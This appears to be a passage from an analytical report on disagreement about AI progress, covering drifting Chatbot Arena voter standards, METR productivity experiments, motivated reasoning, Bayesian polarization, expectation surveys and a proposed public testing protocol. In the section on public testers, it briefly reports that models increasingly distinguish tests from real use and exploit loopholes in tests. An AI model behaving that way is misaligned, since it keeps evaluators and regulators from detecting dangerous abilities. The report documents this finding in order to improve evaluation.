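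However, the log doesn't record what other AI the voters had used. The average quality of the models also rose almost in a straight line (a correlation of 0.99 with time), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. The votes also don't show whether people raised their thresholds or read more closely and noticed more flaws.

### Harder prompts, different voters and other explanations

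People may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. The log doesn't include the prompts themselves, but a language model had labeled each prompt for seven kinds of difficulty, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these labels, the prompt's language, and whether it involved code or mathematics lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 points to 1.63. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, the rise was 1.30 points.

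This is good evidence that harder questions were not the whole explanation, but the labels are crude. Together, the labels and details of the conversation accounted for only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to bias the trend 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones to explain all of the rise. That assumes a complete record could account for only 2.6% of the variation. If it could account for 10%, the unrecorded features would have to bias the trend only 2.7 times as strongly, which is much easier to imagine.

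Prompts that many people had used come closest to a fixed set of questions. Dissatisfaction on those prompts rose by 1.61 points a month, but the standard error was 0.96, so the true rise could have been zero. The most serious alternative explanation therefore remains that people may have asked harder questions over time, in which case part of the growing dissatisfaction would have come from a change in their tasks rather than their standards.

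A change in who votes is a weaker explanation. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month each, and "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though only 11,642 votes met that condition.

These "voters" are codes based on network addresses. Many people in an office or university can share one address, and one person can vote from several. If an address passed from enthusiasts to skeptics, it would look like a single voter becoming harsher. But the rise within addresses was slightly larger than the overall rise. If only the mix of people had changed, it should have been much smaller, since many addresses would keep the same users. Leaving out the most active 1% of addresses, which probably include many of the shared ones, hardly changed the rise within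 addresses. The result for newcomers is less certain, because some of them were surely regular voters with a new address.

The models' answers could also have become worse because companies can change the hidden instructions and settings around a model without changing the model itself. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of the answers. Among the eight models whose answers stayed about the same length, rejections rose more slowly, by 1.16 points a month, but the rise was still clear. A company could make a change that didn't affect length, but it would affect only that company's models, and rejections rose for almost every model with enough votes. Changes to the voting page don't explain the rise either, because rejections kept rising between those changes.

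### Correcting for the drift with unchanged models

Running unchanged old models alongside new ones can reveal a change in the judges as well as a change in the test. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each. "Both are bad" votes had risen significantly for 17 of them, so a site that tracked each model separately would have wrongly concluded that 17 models had declined. For each model, they made a correction in three steps:

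1. They set aside every vote that involved the model.
2. From the remaining pairs of unchanged models, they estimated how much the share of "both are bad" votes had changed in each month.
3. They subtracted that change from the model's own results.

If rejections of a model's pairs rose from 15% to 22%, for example, while rejections of the other pairs rose by 6 points, only 1 point would be left to explain. The correction reduced the average trend by 86%, from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

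The correction removes whatever the models' results have in common, including any effect of harder prompts or a redesigned page, so its success doesn't prove that the voters' standards caused the drift. The cause hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a particular model has changed. But if people now need more from AI, their dissatisfaction is real and worth knowing about, so Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected figures as well.

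### How far the result applies to later models

The votes end in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning models came out and long before most programmers relied on coding agents. About 86% of the votes concerned a single prompt and its answers rather than a long piece of work. The voters had chosen to spend time comparing models, so their standards may have risen faster than other people's. Standards have probably kept rising as better models have come out, but we can't tell from these votes how fast.

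Rising standards should matter least where a computer checks the result. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of what the user expects, and rising standards can't explain a flat score on a test with a fixed answer key. They matter most for writing, advice and conversation, where the user decides what is good enough. Karpathy and others see the least progress in those areas, and rising standards could be part of the reason. However, the modest gains on Chinese conversations were measured by a single automatic judge, and its grading did not get stricter between models.

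Someone who thinks a new model is no better than an old one can ask both the same questions, if the old snapshot is still available, and compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. On Chatbot Arena, the results of such comparisons stayed stable throughout 2024, while people's judgments of whether the answers were acceptable changed.

### Personality and the impression of intelligence

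People can also overestimate a model. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that a developer can easily make a model feel smarter by giving it a better personality. Ruthenis guesses that this is mostly why people loved the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When OpenAI later upgraded GPT-4o, people reported that it "feels much smarter", although it seemed to Ruthenis that OpenAI had changed only the model's personality.

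Ruthenis had a similar experience with Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes long reports. Its summaries seemed dense and intelligent at first. Then Ruthenis decided that most of the text was the usual AI filler, learned to recognize it, and stopped being impressed. Ruthenis first thought highly of the product because of its pleasing style, then less so as their standard rose, perhaps without any change in the product.

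Ruthenis also thinks that users do some of the work they credit to the model. When a model helps with brainstorming or philosophy, the user picks out the promising ideas and interprets vague passages in the most sensible way.

Ruthenis offers no data for any of this, and the essay's wider forecast has held up poorly. Ruthenis predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps" and doubted that longer reasoning would lead to AI solving mathematics, which AI has since done on a large scale. The point about personality doesn't depend on that forecast and has some indirect support. Meta's conversational version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked far above the released version on Chatbot Arena, though the two may have differed in more than style. Researchers could test the point directly by showing people the same facts and reasoning in an appealing style and a flat one, then asking how capable the model was. Even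 then, style isn't always superficial, since a clearly written answer is easier to use.

### Developers who felt faster

A feeling of progress can be wrong even when people have kept records of their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's experiment of February to June 2025, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks. The software projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

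Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Random assignment, with even odds, then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in working time with AI |
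|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers on average believed they had finished it in 80 minutes with AI, when it had taken 119. The developers reported the measured times themselves, so they had a fair idea of how long each task had taken. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

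Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to experts working on projects they already knew well, and the researchers warned against concluding that AI was useless for other work or that later models wouldn't help. The slowdown finding is now out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to distrust similar impressions today.

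METR's second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, pointed to a modest speedup but could not rule out a slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, and the tasks they held back were probably ones they expected it to shorten substantially. This is another reason to think the experiment understated the benefit.

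In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, AI can quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a researcher a long time, but the dashboard may contribute little to the research. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

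Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. If they exaggerated equally for both dates, the growth they reported could still be about right. But they gave both figures in the same survey, and someone who believes that AI has improved will naturally give a lower figure for the past. METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans toward thinking that knowing about the first experiment made its employees more accurate, though they may have overcorrected.

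People may also feel faster because they notice the time they save more than the work they create for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code and the numbers of bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster than those gains. The benefits may still outweigh these drawbacks, because a small drawback can grow quickly and still be small.

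Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based an estimate of the effect of coding agents on output instead of impressions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

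A more direct approach is to give different models to different people at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script, which gives a model additional training, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI or guess how much time it had saved. But the pilot covered a single task whose result could be measured by timing the script, and the gain could be much smaller in work that is harder to score.

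## Motivated reasoning and reasonable disagreement

People on both sides sometimes attribute their opponents' views to self-interest. Skeptics point out that many enthusiasts work for AI companies or own shares in them, and enthusiasts reply that many skeptics have a job or a reputation to protect.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to look for, remember and weigh evidence in ways that favor a conclusion one wants to reach. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argues that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wishes therefore influence their beliefs most where the evidence is open to interpretation. In one of her experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Coffee drinking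 made no such difference among men, whom the claim didn't threaten.

Dan Kahan and colleagues argued in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) that skill with numbers can make motivated reasoning worse. They gave 1,111 Americans invented data to interpret. Some saw results for a skin cream, in which 223 of the 298 people who used it got better (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%). The cream therefore seemed to do harm, even though more users than non-users recovered. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream problem, but on the handgun problem their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics.

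Kahan's critics doubt that such experiments isolate the effect of a motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) pointed out that political groups differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want. A person with good reason to think a result is wrong will check it more carefully, regardless of what they want to be true. Druckman and McGrath (2019) made a similar argument about climate change, where people may disagree because they trust different sources.

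An older experiment avoided this problem by assigning the interests at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had students play the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute over a road accident. Both sides read the same evidence and earned a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. The plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by about $18,500 on average when students learned their role before reading, and by about $6,900 when they learned it afterwards. Interests can therefore distort people's judgment even when they are paid to be accurate, and much of the distortion happens while they read.

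### Interests on every side

AI companies gain customers and investors when people believe that their models are improving quickly. A model release can also come just before a share offering. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and the next day began its roadshow, the presentations at which a company offers its shares to investors before listing them. People who already own such shares gain if others are impressed by the models, while anyone betting on a fall in the price gains from skepticism.

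Safety advocates also have an interest in the gains being large, since rapid progress makes their warnings more urgent. But exaggeration could damage their credibility, and their interests differ. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a company at odds with the safety movement that helped create it, staffed by effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI) and employees with hopes for the share sale.

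A critic with a public record has predictions to defend, but that record can also make a person cautious, as it seems to have done for Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on speech technology. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls with some embarrassment that in the 1990s he was among those promising natural conversation with machines within a few years. It took nearly thirty more years. He now disputes much of what companies claim about agents, yet he calls language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing and accepts that the technology is improving every month.

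Workers whose skills AI might replace have a reason to hope that it is weak. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that 64% of Americans in an Anthropic survey worried that people would lose jobs to AI, and that the worry grew with education. Workers who have built a career on using AI have the opposite interest.

### Whether interests change judgments of AI

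All this shows that motives exist, and somebody could find one for almost anyone in the dispute. But it is much harder to show that these motives change what people think of a model.

Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 gives some evidence that fear of AI doesn't simply lead people to deny its abilities. oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that 75% of them judged AI as good as people or better at research, although nearly half wanted no AI in their own work. In the same survey, 64% worried about jobs, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 39% both worried about jobs and rated AI highly at research (75 + 64 − 100). The worry may even follow from the high rating, because people have less reason to fear losing their jobs to AI they consider useless.

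*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) studied this more directly by having people rate the logic of texts written by humans and by AI. About 90% could tell the AI texts from the human ones. Those who thought AI incapable of reasoning tended to overrate the human texts, while those who thought it capable tended to overrate the AI texts and find more fault with the human arguments. Their scores depended mainly on this prior opinion, and writing style made no difference. One evaluator was dismayed to notice that AI had written a text they had preferred.

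That is good evidence that people's opinion of AI affects how they judge its work, but the opinion need not come from self-interest. Other biases don't involve self-interest either. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that people accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for medical or moral decisions.

Babcock's design would test for motivated reasoning about AI better than the evidence above. Researchers could randomly promise half the judges a bonus if the new model wins and the other half a bonus if the old one wins, and also pay everyone for agreeing with an expert panel. Because the judges would be assigned at random, any average difference between the two groups would come from the bonus.

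### Aumann's agreement theorem

If motives don't explain the disagreement, it may seem odd that honest, intelligent people don't talk it through and agree. The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people must assign the same probability to a claim, even if they have seen different evidence, when two conditions hold. The first is that they have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. The second is that their current probabilities for the claim are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

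The proof is short. Call the claim A and the two probabilities q₁ and q₂. If the numbers are common knowledge, there is a set of possible situations, M, that both people know they are in, and throughout M the first person's probability is q₁ and the second person's is q₂, whatever private evidence each has seen. Averaging over everything the first person might have seen within M gives:

P(A given M) = q₁

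Averaging over everything the second person might have seen gives P(A given M) = q₂. The two people share a prior, so they use the same P, and therefore q₁ = q₂.

For example, suppose two people start at 50% on whether a new model has improved. Each privately runs a test that both know to be right 80% of the time, with independent errors. One person's test indicates improvement and the other's indicates none, so they move to 80% and 20% respectively. Once they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's result. The results cancel out, and both return to 50% without having seen each other's test.

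Private evidence alone therefore doesn't explain why a disagreement lasts. Neither of Aumann's conditions holds in the dispute about AI. People rarely give a probability for a precise claim, and "much better" may refer to different tasks or different versions, so their opinions are not common knowledge. They also suspect one another of bias, so they don't treat an opinion as a fair summary of the evidence behind it. They don't share a prior either, because they have different assumptions about how AI companies behave.

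In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued that most lasting disagreements are dishonest, meaning that people think themselves more rational than others without good reason and don't seek the truth as they claim to. In their view, different priors don't justify disagreement, because people should ask why their own starting assumptions deserve more trust than anyone else's. It is fair to ask this of people who argue about AI, but some of their assumptions differ for ordinary reasons, such as having worked at companies that behaved differently.

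### How the same scores can push people apart

Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 50% on whether a company's new model has really improved, and then its benchmark scores jump. Anna thinks a jump has a probability of 0.8 if the model improved and 0.2 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Ben thinks that companies without real gains tune their models harder to the tests. He gives a jump a probability of only 0.3 if the model improved, and 0.6 if it didn't:

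(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 33%

They have seen the same scores, neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and they have moved in opposite directions. Starting at 50% on the same question did not give them a common prior in Aumann's sense, because that would have required the same assumptions about tuning. If they treat further jumps as independent evidence, they move even further apart:

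| Jumps in scores | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 94% | 20% |
| 3 | 98% | 11% |

Psychologists call this belief polarization. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both reported holding their original view more strongly afterwards. Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that people who reason correctly can also polarize if they have different background beliefs, as Anna and Ben do, so the 1979 result doesn't prove irrationality, although many people thought it did. Polarization may also be unusual. Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for it in three large survey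 experiments and found that people generally changed their views in the direction of the evidence, including those who disliked it.

Evidence that Anna and Ben interpret in the same way can bring their views closer, but more benchmark scores won't. Suppose an outsider writes new tasks that the company could not have tuned for, and both agree that a large gain on them has a probability of 0.9 if the model improved and 0.1 if it didn't. If the model makes that gain after the first jump in scores, Anna's confidence that it improved rises from 80% to 97% and Ben's from 33% to 82%, which narrows the gap from 47 points to 15. They could also investigate the assumption they disagree about by finding out how often companies have produced a jump in scores without real gains.

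### Whether to move toward the other person

Until such evidence arrives, Anna has to decide what to make of Ben's disagreement. Philosophers discuss this question for epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are usually equally reliable divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) that both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga's equal weight view, from the same year, gives a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own. If Anna and Ben averaged their numbers after the first jump, both would end at about 57%.

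Thomas Kelly defended the opposite answer in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). On his view, if Anna has judged the evidence correctly, Ben's error gives her no good reason to abandon her conclusion. But the person who has made the mistake feels equally entitled to follow this advice. The equal weight view also has a problem, because able philosophers reject it and its supporters therefore seem obliged to become less confident in it.

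People who argue about AI are seldom peers in this strict sense. An engineer who has used an unreleased model for a month knows things that an outside critic doesn't, and the critic may know more about how tests fail. Averaging can then give the wrong answer. If two people have each reached 80% from independent evidence, the average is still 80%, but their combined evidence supports 94%. It makes more sense to exchange reasons first and average only over the disagreement they still can't explain. For Anna and Ben, that would mean discussing how companies tune for tests, which they can investigate, instead of averaging their opinions of the model.

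### Telling motive from evidence

Ben's assumptions could themselves be motivated, since he may dislike AI companies and have chosen probabilities that let him dismiss good news. We could check by asking him, before the scores come out, what he would conclude from flat ones. By his figures, a flat score has a probability of 0.7 if the model improved and 0.4 if it didn't, so it should raise his confidence that the model improved from 50% to 64%. If he treats rising scores as proof of tuning and flat scores as proof of stagnation, he is not following his own probabilities. A consistent person can't expect to become more skeptical whatever the scores are. An enthusiast makes the same mistake if he takes high scores as proof of progress and low ones as proof that the test was bad.

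Some people in the wider debate do commit themselves in advance. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which gives his opponents something to measure. He also admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the two agreed on more than expected and finished with predictions for 2027, such as Erdil's that AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store. Erdil's estimate would rise from 20% to 50%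 if he saw evidence that was four times as likely to appear if Kokotajlo's scenario is coming as if it isn't.

Another test for bias is to have people judge results blind. If someone prefers the new model's answers only when they know which model wrote them, the label is affecting their judgment. Blinding works better for comparing two models than for comparing AI with people, because readers often recognize AI text. It also removes the effects of prior belief and self-interest together, so it can reveal a bias but not which of the two caused it.

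People can also check whether they apply the same standard to welcome and unwelcome findings. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the death-penalty experiment with added instructions. Bias fell when people were told to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, but telling them to be fair and unbiased did little. Asking this question could help a skeptic who dismisses METR's time horizons because they mostly concern software, but often quotes METR's finding that AI slowed down 16 software developers. It could also help an enthusiast who trusts the scores a company chose for its launch but rejects the records of its agents' daily work as too messy.

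### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Patel is a useful case because he changed his mind in public and gave his reasons. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he suggested a 60% chance of AGI (roughly, AI with human-level general ability) by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

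Podcasters have some incentive to make dramatic forecasts, because they attract an audience. But Patel's forecast went against his own earlier arguments. He had spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn as people do limits their usefulness. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, helped him with the essay and presumably made a good case for rapid progress. We can't tell from any of this whether Patel's conclusion is right.

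His main evidence was mathematics, where he had come close to naming a test in advance. Two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that knew so much didn't connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. Models have since done so in mathematics on a large scale, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that over the summer the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day to more than $7,000, but this doesn't measure what they got from the agents.

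The essay also contains evidence against its conclusion. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research, unlike mathematics, depends mostly on trying well-defined ideas and measuring the results. The forecast depends heavily on this comparison, which no number of proofs can establish.

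*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader called Jim, who asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, because Jim did and was seeing nothing of the kind. Patel replied that he used it daily and that current models were worse than humans at almost everything. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He and Jim may hardly disagree about what today's tools can do for an ordinary job, but they differ over what success in mathematics implies about the next few years.

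### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

A pair of surveys from August 2026 found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. According to 9bow (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the work, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert. The tasks ranged from everyday email to a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations for 2030:

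| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The two middle rows cover only US adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work. The public could also answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The polling company repeated the survey with other adults in September, and the figure rose from 39% to 44%.

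The last row concerns the present, so people don't fully agree about today's AI. They can agree on what AI can do and still save different amounts of time with it, because their tools and tasks differ. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, far more than most other workers have seen.

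Sacher and colleagues think this difference in experience explains the gap in expectations. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong, so the groups don't seem to have different theories of the economy.

Self-interest remains a possible explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it polled its staff, and it published the results itself. The staff didn't rate AI's present abilities more highly than the public did, which suggests that wishful thinking didn't color everything they believed about AI. But on Kunda's account, we would expect wishes to influence forecasts more than judgments of present abilities, because nobody can check the forecasts yet, while anyone can try out the models. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so the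 staff may have held this belief before they had a stake in it.

A poll of people who use the same tools as Anthropic's staff but own no shares in an AI company would help separate these explanations. If they expected as much from AI by 2030 as the staff do, experience with the tools would be the more likely cause. If their answers were closer to the public's, self-interest or the kind of person who joins Anthropic would become a more plausible explanation.

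## What evidence would settle the question for policymakers

When a company announces a better model, different government offices need different facts about it. A security ministry wants to know whether the model can do a few dangerous things at all, such as breaking into a hospital's network. A labor ministry wants to know whether employers are hiring fewer people, which depends on many things besides the model. A procurement office wants to know whether its staff would get more done with the new version than with the one they have.

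*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments base security measures on what models can do and whether that alters existing risks, such as the balance between attackers and defenders. Under this approach, workforce policy could wait for effects that show up in the market. The paper comes from the research organization RAND, and language models did most of the drafting under the researchers' direction.

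Officials also need different degrees of certainty. Suppose an official thinks that a model has become much better at hacking with probability *p*. A new rule is worth having if:

*p* > cost of a needless rule / (cost of a needless rule + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a dangerous improvement would do 19 times as much harm as a needless rule, an official should act when the probability of such an improvement is above 5%. A buyer who would lose as much from a needless upgrade as from a missed one should upgrade only when the probability of a useful improvement is above 50%. If each puts the probability at 30%, the official should act and the buyer should wait.

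The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The formula can't remove this dilemma, because nobody can estimate well how much harm each mistake would do, but it shows why one standard of proof won't suit every ministry.

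### Evidence for each kind of dispute

The right evidence also depends on why people disagree. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Source of disagreement | Evidence that would resolve it | Example of a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Separate success rates for each occupation, combined under several published task mixes | Programming rises 30 points and letter writing 4 |
| Versions | The same tasks on dated snapshots, with each model in the same two harnesses | The old model gains 12 points from the new harness, and the new model adds only 3 |
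| Selection | A list of models and tests that the tester publishes beforehand, followed by every result | The new model wins on 11 of 20 tests and loses on 9 |
| Private tests | An outside body that reruns the test and inspects the tasks | The auditor gets 21 of 30, as the company did, but finds four wrong answers in the key |
| Standards | Blind comparisons with an unchanged old model, by the same graders | Graders reject more answers than last year but still prefer the new model's |
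| Real work | Random assignment of jobs to the old model, the new model or no AI | Staff finish 10% more cases with the new model than with the old one |

Evidence that resolves one of these disputes may not resolve another. For instance, a blind comparison might show that graders prefer the new model's letters, but not that a benefits office sends out more letters when it uses that model.

### What public testers publish

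Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They also report that pre-release testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, but it makes no specific policy recommendations and comes out only about once a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, METR had recorded successes on tasks that take about a working week, though at a lower standard of reliability.

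Governments also run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after testing more than 30 models in two years. Models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Security ministries need this kind of evidence. Companies often give the institute access to models before release, but they do so voluntarily. The report describes trends across many models instead of ranking products, so it is little help to someone choosing between two of them.

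The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, has published comparisons of named models. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found the American models ahead, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. It could download DeepSeek's models and run them itself, so there is no doubt about which versions of them it tested. But some of the benchmarks were its own private ones, and the American government wants American AI to lead, so it would be better if another country's institute repeated the tests.

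Nongovernmental testers sometimes get more access to companies' models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first study of risks across the industry. Its later assessment of Anthropic was more restricted. Testers who need a company's consent for access can't promise a government the same measurements every year.

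All this work concentrates on dangerous abilities and on AI research. A ministry that wants to know whether models have improved at accounting or at answering letters from the public will find little evidence in it.

### A protocol for repeated measurement

A public body could fill that gap by running tests every six months. Each part of the testing described below has been tried somewhere, and most of the value would come from combining the parts and repeating them.

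1. Before the round, the body publishes a list of the models it will test, with the dated snapshot, harness and effort setting of each. It also posts a hash of the tasks and scoring rules.
2. It tests two frozen reference models in every round, so that it can detect a change in the tasks or the graders, like the growing strictness of Chatbot Arena's voters. These should be open models that it keeps on its own machines, together with their harnesses.
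3. Professionals in several occupations write tasks from their own work, and the body keeps these out of public view. After each round it retires a third of them at random, publishes those and commissions replacements.
4. Other professionals do the same tasks with the same files and time limit. The body records their failures as well as their times.
5. Graders who don't know whether a person or a model produced an answer judge it against a pass mark and also on a finer scale.
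6. The body publishes a success rate for each occupation with a 95% confidence interval, then combines the rates under several task mixes. Readers can enter their own weights.
7. In a few workplaces, it randomly assigns jobs to a frozen reference model, the new model or no AI, and counts finished work that the employer accepts.

Keeping old models available for comparison takes planning. METR reports that when it moved to a new test suite, some of the older models it had tested were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. After two years, a tester that hasn't stored the whole setup may have nothing to compare new models with.

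The finer grading scale can show progress that a pass mark would hide. None of the evaluations that models designed for METR passed as useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both facts are relevant to a government that wants early warning of automated AI research.

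The protocol also has to include work that computers can't grade, because training generally improves hard-to-measure abilities more slowly, as OpenAI's chief scientist concedes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

Trials that assign some people to work without AI will run into METR's recruitment problem, because people who rely on AI refuse to give it up. Comparing the old model with the new one avoids this problem and matches the choice most buyers now face. A group without AI is still worth including where enough staff will accept it, since only that comparison can show whether AI helps at all.

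### One invented round

Suppose the body tests both models on the same 200 tasks in each of four occupations and gets these success rates. The intervals account for the shared tasks.

| Occupation | Reference model | New model | Gain in points (95% interval) | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 40% | 70% | 30 (22 to 38) | 80% |
| Accounting | 50% | 65% | 15 (8 to 22) | 85% |
| Letters to the public | 60% | 64% | 4 (−2 to 10) | 82% |
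| Policy drafting | 45% | 48% | 3 (−4 to 10) | 75% |

A government computing department whose work is 70% programming and 10% each letters, accounting and drafting gets a weighted gain of 23 points, with an interval from 18 to 29. A benefits office might give letters 60% of the weight, accounting 20%, drafting 15% and programming 5%, for a gain of 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11. The benefits office's gain is clearly above zero even though the gain in letters alone isn't, and most of that certainty comes from accounting.

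This year's best model passed on 64% of the letters, down from 72% for last year's best. The reference model's pass rate also fell, from 70% to 60%, and that model hasn't changed, so the letters must have become harder or the graders stricter. The best model's lead over the reference model went from 2 points to 4, but each lead has an interval of about 6 points either way, so officials should conclude that the round shows no clear change in letter writing.

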